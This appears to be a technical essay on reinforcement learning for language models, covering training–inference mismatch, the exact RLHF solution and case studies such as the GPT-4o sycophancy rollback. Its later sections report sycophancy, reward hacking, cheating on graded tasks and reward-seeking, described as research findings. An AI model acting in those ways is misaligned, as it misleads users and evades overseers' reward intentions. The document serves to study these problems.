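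Large differences between the training and inference programs are more common in mixture-of-experts models. At each layer, a router sends the token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small rounding difference can change which ones it picks. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these models with an ordinary (dense) model from the same Qwen family. The two programs chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers on average, and agreed in every layer for only 8% of the tokens. Among the most likely next tokens, the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of cases, compared with 0.003% for the dense model. Even for tokens where all the experts matched, the differences were about three times as widely spread as in the dense model, so expert choice doesn't explain the whole gap.

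Rounding can also affect the weights themselves. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes this as a hidden source of mismatch. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding a millionth to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged.

Stale weights would cause a mismatch even with exact arithmetic. Some responses take far longer than others, especially when an agent uses tools, and waiting for the slowest leaves most of the hardware idle. Many developers therefore run generation and training at the same time, so the trainer may update the weights before a response is finished. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on RadixArk's training software, defines the staleness of a group of responses as the trainer's current version number minus that of the oldest version used to generate any part of the group. If the trainer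 is at version 44 and one response began under version 40, the whole group has staleness 4. The software discards groups that exceed a chosen limit.

### How small differences add up

Write $\pi$ for the trainer's distribution over responses and $\mu$ for the inference engine's. The gradient that training needs, for a reward $R$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

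The responses come from $\mu$, so the right-hand side is the one to use. A trainer that leaves out the ratio $\pi/\mu$ computes a different gradient. Training is then off-policy, even if both programs have the latest weights.

Including the ratio, a method called importance sampling, fixes this in principle. But the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so the errors in log-probability add up. In a response of 10,000 tokens, an error of 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 10, which makes the ratio wrong by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the errors are instead independent, with mean zero and a typical size of 0.001, they mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about $0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, which changes the ratio by about 10%.

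A few responses with very large ratios could dominate an update, so developers cap the ratio (truncated importance sampling) or ignore tokens or responses whose ratio is too large (masked importance sampling). Both methods make training steadier but bring back some of the bias.

Marek and Ryabinin explain why even a small bias can do harm. For a single token, with $s = \nabla \log \pi$, the average uncorrected update splits into two parts:

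$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\, s] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[s] + \text{Cov}_\mu(R, s)$$

The covariance reflects which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term, called drift, is zero when the trainer and the inference engine give tokens the same probabilities. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 50%, the inference engine gives it 51%, and every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Each appearance of the token still pushes its logit (its score before conversion to a probability) up by 0.5, and each absence pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = +0.01, so the token becomes more likely even though the rewards don't favour it. The engine then receives the new weights and again gives the token too high a probability, so the next update pushes in the same direction.

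Supervised fine-tuning can remain stable when the training text comes from people or an entirely different model, a much larger mismatch than in online reinforcement learning. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this stability to the fixed target, since the demonstrations don't change as the model learns to match them. In online reinforcement learning, the target is a distorted copy of the model and changes along with it. The argument from infrastructure therefore applies far more to reinforcement learning than to supervised fine-tuning.

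### Experiments that change only the software

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) proposed fixing the mismatch simply by switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, an older number format. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for range and 7 for precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 uses 5 for range and 10 for precision, so the next number is about 1.00098. FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,500, but standard software works around that. The switch made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

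The training test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved in 20 to 80% of its attempts. Because the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound training run should approach 100% on them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping the ratio for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. Masking whole responses prevented the collapse, but accuracy stopped at 95%. With FP16, a basic policy gradient that included the ratio reached 99%. It also scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the best BF16 run.

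The model scored about the same at mathematics in either format before reinforcement learning, so higher precision alone did not make it better. The gain could still have come from more accurate updates rather than closer agreement between the programs. That explanation is less likely because training in BF16 was also stable when the inference engine used 32-bit numbers. Generation took nearly three times as long in that setup.

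The zero-mismatch study of May 2026 is a cleaner test. It introduced VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's own model code and fixes the order of additions, so that the engine and the trainer produce identical probabilities. The researchers trained a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, and kept everything else the same. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

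A smaller model trained with GRPO gave a similar result. Its reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, while with vLLM it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps and was close to zero by step 1,665. The conclusion held with other random seeds. The researchers also checked whether updates had their intended effect on individual tokens during the first ten steps of training on GSM8K. They found that 17.3% of the changes in token probability went in the wrong direction with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

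These results are strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, but a change to the algorithm can compensate for the mismatch. When the researchers combined a cap on token ratios with a rule for rejecting whole responses, the vLLM run came close to the VeXact run. They chose this combination by comparing candidates with VeXact, which most developers can't do.

### Steady errors and growing ones

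Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of arithmetic and stale weights. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the trainer's distribution when it uses the weights the inference engine currently has. Then for each token

$$\log \frac{\pi}{\mu} = \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}$$

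The middle term, the policy lag, comes from stale weights. The last term, the numerical discrepancy, comes from the arithmetic.

One study trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. In one set of runs, the inference engine generated responses in FP8, an 8-bit format. In another, its weights were never updated during the 40 training steps. With FP8, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token. With stale weights, the policy lag grew about a hundredfold, because each biased update moved the trainer further from the inference engine's old weights and made the next update more biased.

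The table shows the percentage of new puzzles solved by the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2%. Score centering is Marek and Ryabinin's method of subtracting the drift.

| Correction | FP8 engine | Stale engine |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs in agreement (reference) | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
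| Both of the last two | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centering completely removed the performance loss from FP8 but did much worse with stale weights. The test set had only 64 puzzles, with eight attempts each, but the contrast is too large to be noise. The FP8 runs also show that a large ratio isn't always harmful. On long responses the errors added up to a log ratio of 8.9, or a ratio of more than 7,000, yet any bias left after correction was no larger than the ordinary noise in the updates.

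PPO's score of zero conflicts with Marek and Ryabinin's finding that PPO could work with stale weights. Li and colleagues trace this to the policy against which PPO limits its updates. Their PPO runs used the trainer's weights from just before each batch, so the limit did not cover the lag that had already built up. When they used the inference engine's weights instead, as part of their own correction, the model solved 31.7% of the puzzles. Whether a PPO program trains successfully can therefore depend on which weights it uses for this limit.

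Both studies deliberately used severe conditions, and milder mismatch may do no visible harm. When Marek and Ryabinin trained the 30-billion Qwen model with an FP8 engine and no correction, training stayed stable for 800 steps and reached 58% training accuracy. It collapsed within 200 steps only when they also compressed the engine's stored context to 4 bits. But Qiu and colleagues saw accuracy drop in an 8-billion model with uncorrected FP8. The difference may be due to response length, since they allowed up to 20,000 tokens and Marek and Ryabinin used short responses. With a cap on token ratios, Qiu and colleagues' FP8 runs closely matched BF16, and generation was up to 44% faster.

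The best remedy also depends on the model. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and averaged their scores over five mathematics benchmarks. FP16 hardly helped. The smallest model averaged 31.0 both with FP16 and with no correction, probably because higher precision doesn't guarantee that the two programs choose the same experts. Their own method, which caps the ratio more tightly for tokens the model is confident about, raised this average to 34.8. Badly chosen limits were worse than none, and one version that also raised very small ratios lowered the average to 6.0.

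Developers now often deal with several causes at once. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which generation and training share one engine and one set of weights. Both compute the final scores in 32 bits, and training reuses the expert choices recorded during generation. Responses could still be stale, and the developers did not correct for this. Kernels that always add numbers in the same order used to slow generation considerably, but *Detent* (2026) presents a way to use them at close to normal speed.

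### Mismatch as an optimisation problem

Zhang, Li and colleagues argued in *Beyond Precision* (February 2026) that the mismatch partly results from how training proceeds. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed around step 300, and the mismatch rose sharply at the same time. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth prevented the collapse and kept the mismatch low, whereas switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse.

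They argue from theory that, for a small learning rate $\eta$, the progress from each update is roughly proportional to $\eta$, while the harm from noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the rate therefore roughly halves the progress but cuts the harm to a quarter. They also proved that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the length of the response, so tripling the length makes this limit nine times as high.

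Starting with a low learning rate would waste time, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a warning sign of instability. In both models they studied, the average response length tripled within a few steps, at around step 110 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 for the 8-billion-parameter model. They halved the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times that step number until it reached a tenth of its starting value, and both runs remained stable. The rule comes from only two models, and its timing matters, since an interval of 250 steps instead of 204 was too long to keep the 4-billion-parameter model stable.

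Neither the learning-rate result nor the FP16 result rules out mismatch as the cause. Drift changes the model through its updates, so smaller updates also slow the drift. FP16 reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, and the remainder could still build up. The VeXact comparison is more informative. A collapse due to optimisation alone should happen even when the two programs agree exactly, but no collapse occurred when they did, at the same learning rate.

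But Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the mismatch is not a fixed property of the software. It grew during training, and stale weights can't explain the growth because every update used fresh responses. Li and colleagues measured a steady numerical discrepancy, but their runs ended after 40 steps, so their result doesn't contradict this. Qiu and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow during training in a mixture-of-experts model, though not in a dense one.

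The two accounts are compatible if mismatch biases the updates and the biased updates lead to weights for which rounding matters more. Eliminating the mismatch or making the updates smaller would then break the cycle. Training Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model with a zero-mismatch engine at the original learning rate would test this. If the model still collapsed at around step 300, something other than mismatch would have to be the cause.

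### Fair comparisons, and what the studies leave out

The evidence partly supports the infrastructure claim, since a change of software turned failed runs into successful ones with the data and the stated algorithm held fixed. That is a larger effect than most differences between algorithms. But the effect seems to level off once a run is stable. Corrected FP8 runs performed about as well as BF16 runs despite a larger mismatch, and for the 30-billion model in Yu and colleagues' tests, the best correction beat no correction by only 1.6 points. None of these studies varied the quality of the data, so they can't show that infrastructure matters more than data does.

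Infrastructure effects do cast doubt on some comparisons of algorithms. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 tests, different methods reached peaks from 73% to 95% in the same framework, but in FP16 they were almost indistinguishable. Much of the difference in BF16 therefore reflected how well each algorithm tolerated a software fault. Other implementation details can distort comparisons in the same way, as ScaleRL's gain from 32-bit precision and OXRL's seeding bug did.

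The researchers in these studies measured training stability and test scores, mostly on mathematics or number puzzles, though Yu and colleagues also tested one model on general knowledge and coding. None tested whether the models refused different requests, changed their tone or became more sycophantic. Collapsed runs give little insight into how released assistants acquire such traits, because no developer would release a collapsed model. Drift could in principle alter a model's style, since it favours some tokens regardless of reward, but the researchers did not design these experiments to detect that. More reliable software mainly lets a model learn more of what its reward favours. If the reward favours agreeing that the capital of France is Lyon, removing the mismatch would probably make the model agree more often.

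## Why optimising a reward changes behaviour

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with mistaken users, the change in its behaviour depends on the size of the reward, on β, and on how often the model agreed with them before training. The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how these three factors combine.

### Deriving the exact solution

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training can give each possible response $y$ any probability $\pi(y)$, as long as the probabilities sum to one. The RLHF objective is then

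$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the two sums become one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ are not probabilities, because they don't sum to one. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

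$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't affect $\beta \log Z$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Under $\pi^*$, each response's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z$.

### How far a behaviour moves

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects it, and agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting it. With β = 1, the weight of agreeing responses is multiplied by $e$, or about 2.72. Their weight becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, against 0.8 for the correcting responses, so the model now agrees 0.54/1.34, or about 40%, of the time. The table shows other cases. The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

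| Agreement before | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | 40% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | +1 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 20% | −1 | 8.4% | 3.3% | about 0.001% |

If $p$ is the rate of agreement before training and $\Delta$ is the reward gap, training adds $\Delta/\beta$ to the log-odds of agreement, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by the equation given earlier for two responses.

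Earlier training determines where the model's behaviour starts, the sign of the reward gap determines which way it moves, and the size of the gap divided by β determines how far. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right. If a developer uses better demonstrations to cut starting agreement from 20% to 1%, agreement at β = 1 ends at 2.7% instead of 40%. But at β = 0.1, a reward gap of only 0.32 returns agreement to 20%.

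Doubling the reward gap has the same effect as halving β, so neither is more important in general. In its behavioural selection model, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly proposes that the patterns in a trained model depend on how likely they were beforehand and how strongly training selects for them. It compares this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence reweights prior beliefs. *Select and Improve*, a 2026 study of reasoning, found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, so the variety of that data is also important.

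### When agreement and reward go together

Rewards also vary among the agreeing responses and among the correcting ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a result that covers this. They write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a larger β means stronger optimisation in their paper. With β as the KL coefficient, their theorem for any measure of behaviour $g$ is

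$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\, \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

If $g$ is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for any other, the left-hand side is the change in the rate of agreement. The covariance is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others. The covariance depends only on the reference model's responses and their rewards, so a developer could in principle estimate the direction of the change before training.

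For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the right-hand side simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and $m_0$ that of the others. In the first example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1)/1.34, or about 0.20, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification practically disappears for a model that is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This holds only when optimisation is mild enough. At β = 0.1, the model in the table goes from agreeing 1% of the time to 99.6%, because the weight of the few agreeing responses grows by more than enough to offset the small $p(1-p)$.

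Stronger optimisation, meaning a smaller β, can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correcting response gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing responses get 0 and 10% get 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, and with β = 2 their share falls from 20% to 17%. But their share rises to 21% with β = 1 and to 58% with β = 0.5, because the few high-scoring responses contribute most of the exponential average. A developer who saw sycophancy fall in a mild run could see it rise in a stronger run with the same reward model.

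Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, has a similar effect without changing the model's weights. If $U(y)$ is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than $y$, the change in behaviour is

$$N\, \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

If every agreeing response scores higher than every correcting one, the highest-scoring of $N$ samples agrees whenever at least one of them does. A model that agrees 20% of the time then gives an agreeing answer 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen. A model that agrees 1% of the time reaches only 15% with sixteen samples. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter here, because selection depends only on the ranking.

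### From annotators' preferences to a reward gap

In preference-based training, the reward gap comes from the annotators. Shapira and colleagues show that what matters is how they judge mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Let $P$ be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response in such a pair. The bias is the average log-odds of that preference:

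$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

With unlimited data and preferences that fit the reward model's logistic formula, the average reward gap equals $B$. If annotators prefer the agreeing response 73% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is the one point used in the earlier example, and if they prefer it 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41. At β = 0.1, even the smaller gap multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree about 94% of the time, although annotators preferred the agreeing response only 60% of the time.

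The gap $B$ can be negative even when annotators choose the agreeing response in most comparisons. Suppose they favour it 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but in the tenth the correction is so good that they choose it 99% of the time. The agreeing response still wins 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, and mild optimisation reduces agreement. A few excellent corrections among the candidate responses can therefore outweigh a mild bias towards agreement in most pairs.

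Annotators might prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. The conjecture would apply to users' ratings of their own chats, which OpenAI used in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 because the model was sycophantic.

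### What Shapira and colleagues measured

To find out how common such reward gaps are, the researchers took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added a user's mistake. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128.

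The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the first answer, and it was similar across datasets and types of reward model. The correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models did not favour agreement in general.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a model that had only been through SFT. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This gives the theory only limited support, since a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to select it. The test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses carries over to responses that another model writes freely.

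A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version. This can happen even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, when the model starts out mostly correct. Suppose it agrees with 5% of false beliefs, and the reward gap for agreeing over correcting is +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest. With β = 0.5, agreement rises to 28% on the first group and falls to 0.7% on the second. The overall rate doubles to about 10% because a rate of 5% can rise much further than it can fall.

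Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The model trained with this penalty is closer, in KL divergence, to the model ordinary RLHF would produce than any other model that agrees no more often than the reference model. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing response to a prompt by the same amount, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change. When agreement adds exactly one unit of reward, the penalty is 1 for any β. In the example with a few very high-scoring agreeing responses, the penalty is about 0.86 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 2, so a developer who changes β may have to change the penalty too.

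The researchers did not train a model with this correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Training would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Even a perfect correction would leave the original 20% in place, because it only prevents an increase. Lowering that figure would take a larger penalty or better data at an earlier stage.

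### What the exact solution leaves out

Training usually stops before it reaches the exact solution. If a run has no KL penalty, as in much of RLVR, β is zero and the solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. How far the model moves then depends on the number and size of the updates.

Stopping early also makes the starting point matter more. In the exact solution, a given reward gap adds the same amount to the log-odds whether agreement begins at 20% or 1%. But in a simple model with one adjustable log-odds value, an ordinary policy-gradient update adds an amount proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta$, which is about 16 times smaller at 1% than at 20%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, uses the phrase "rich-get-richer" for dynamics in which such early differences grow.

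Very rare behaviours may never appear during training. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million and earns two more units of reward than any other. At β = 0.1, the exact solution gives it more than 99% of the probability. But a run with 100,000 prompts and eight responses to each would probably produce it once or not at all, so training would have little or no chance to reinforce it.

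The derivation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show how much this can matter. They used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, supposedly from another person. They varied how often the hints were right, then tested each trained model on 512 questions with wrong hints.

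When at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. When only 10% or 25% were right, or training included no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect on its answers. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess.

The reward in this experiment was accurate, and on any prompt with a wrong hint it favoured ignoring the hint. Applied to each prompt separately, the exact solution would make the model follow wrong hints less often. Instead, the model followed them more often, because following hints earned rewards on other prompts and the habit spread. With the reward rule and the algorithm held fixed, the choice of training prompts determined whether the habit grew. Copying a hint may be easier than doing the sum for a model this small, so the result may not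 be a good guide to how larger models come to flatter users.

Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with an equation that does not assume training has finished. Let $s$ score a response for some trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates changes in a trait to the reproductive success of the animals that have it. In the hint experiment, the sum of these estimates over training came within 0.033 of the measured change. The close match suggests that the sampling was sound, but it doesn't test the equation, which is true by definition for any update. Calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can account for a change only after it has happened.

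They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on GSM8K. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore predicted the direction of its change fairly well, but not the size.

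Helpful behaviour can also spread beyond what a model was trained on. OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness into a model's usual reinforcement learning, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is assigned).

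In other cases the spread has limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks, but it still refused harmful requests from ordinary users unless the prompt presented the request as part of a graded task. The exact solution can't predict which prompts a behaviour will spread to, because that depends on how the network represents the prompts.

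### Varied training and reward-seeking

If training on one task also changes behaviour on others, the mix of tasks should affect which behaviours become stronger. This matters for reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. A model could instead score well by learning separate good habits for each task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

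An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The model divides a model's responses in each environment into reward-seeking ones and ones that rely on local skills, which are useful mainly in that environment. If $q$ is the share of reward-seeking responses, the expected reward is

$$q \times (\text{reward when reward-seeking}) + (1-q) \times (\text{reward from local skills})$$

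Reinforcement learning raises $q$ when reward-seeking earns more, but it also improves the local skills, which can remove that advantage, so the outcome depends on whether reward-seeking or the local skills change faster. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and half of each update's effect on reward-seeking carries over to every other environment, while local skills don't carry over. With one environment, both get 1,000 updates. With 100 environments, the local skills in each get 10 updates, while reward-seeking gets 10 plus half of the other 990, the equivalent of 505.

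In the toy model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate. *Physics of RL* finds that this relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations in which some environments resembled each other more than others gave a similar pattern. But the result depends on assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic also transfers well without being reward-seeking, so varied training might favour general skills instead. The post's author acknowledges that the assumptions are strong and unrealistic and that the model's features still need empirical support. Testing the hypothesis about variety would require training runs that differ only in how varied their environments are.

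The direct evidence about reward-seeking is mixed and concerns the amount of reinforcement learning rather than its variety. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run. They fine-tuned each copy on documents describing the preferences of its grader and of someone else, such as its users. Copies from later in the run followed the grader's preferences more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and did not find the effect. The models differ in data, training scale and starting point, so the failed replication doesn't show which of these matters. It suggests that RLVR does not always measurably increase reward-seeking.

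## Cases in which reward signals or small datasets changed a model's conduct

### What each stage added to InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues measured the effects of SFT and PPO by asking contractors to compare responses from successive versions of a model. The base model, GPT-3, came last. Adding a few worked examples to its prompt helped, SFT helped more, and the version trained with PPO, InstructGPT, did best. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

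InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Both had the same base model and demonstrations, so the difference comes from what was added after SFT. But that included rankings for about 33,000 prompts as well as PPO, and no baseline used extra demonstrations that took the same amount of human work. The gain therefore can't be credited to the algorithm alone.

The choice of SFT data mattered about as much. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 model won 27%, although the SFT model was trained on only about 13,000 prompts. The smaller dataset had an advantage because many of its prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did the test prompts.

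In tasks that should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. These figures compare the finished model with GPT-3, so they don't show how much each stage of training contributed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

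On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). It began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

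The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how reward changes that look harmless separately can together make a model agree with false beliefs more often. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time before reinforcement learning, β is 0.5, and agreeing earns one point less than correcting the user. Training lowers agreement to 3.3%. Raising the reward for agreeing by 0.4 points brings the final rate to 7.0%, a rise that a test might miss. Three such changes together bring it to 27%, higher than before training. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, so these numbers are only an illustration.

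OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial was also likely to favour a model trained to earn approval, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

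The update clearly caused the change in behaviour, since restoring the old version removed it. The role of the user ratings is inferred, because OpenAI published no training runs that added the update's changes one at a time, and the rollback reversed them all together. The company described its explanation as an early assessment and said that each change may have played a part.

### Goblins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI examined why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It reported that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a fuller investigation.

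Mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

The system prompt could explain part of this, so OpenAI also examined the reward. For the same reinforcement learning tasks, it compared responses that contained creature words with responses that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher on the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality.

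This comparison controls for the task but not for other features of the response. Responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and goblins could have become more common even if the reward favoured only the playfulness. When Soubki and colleagues simulated GRPO, a trait that the reward ignored still became more common if it tended to occur in better responses.

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. If mentions rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy responses, for example, they would have risen from about 0.013% to 0.05% of other responses. When behaviours are this rare, equal proportional growth means that training added about the same amount to the log-odds in both settings, so the reward's effect carried over almost fully to prompts on which it was never used.

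The habit then entered the training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a habit more common in the model's responses, developers reuse some of those responses as demonstrations, and the next round of SFT reinforces the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

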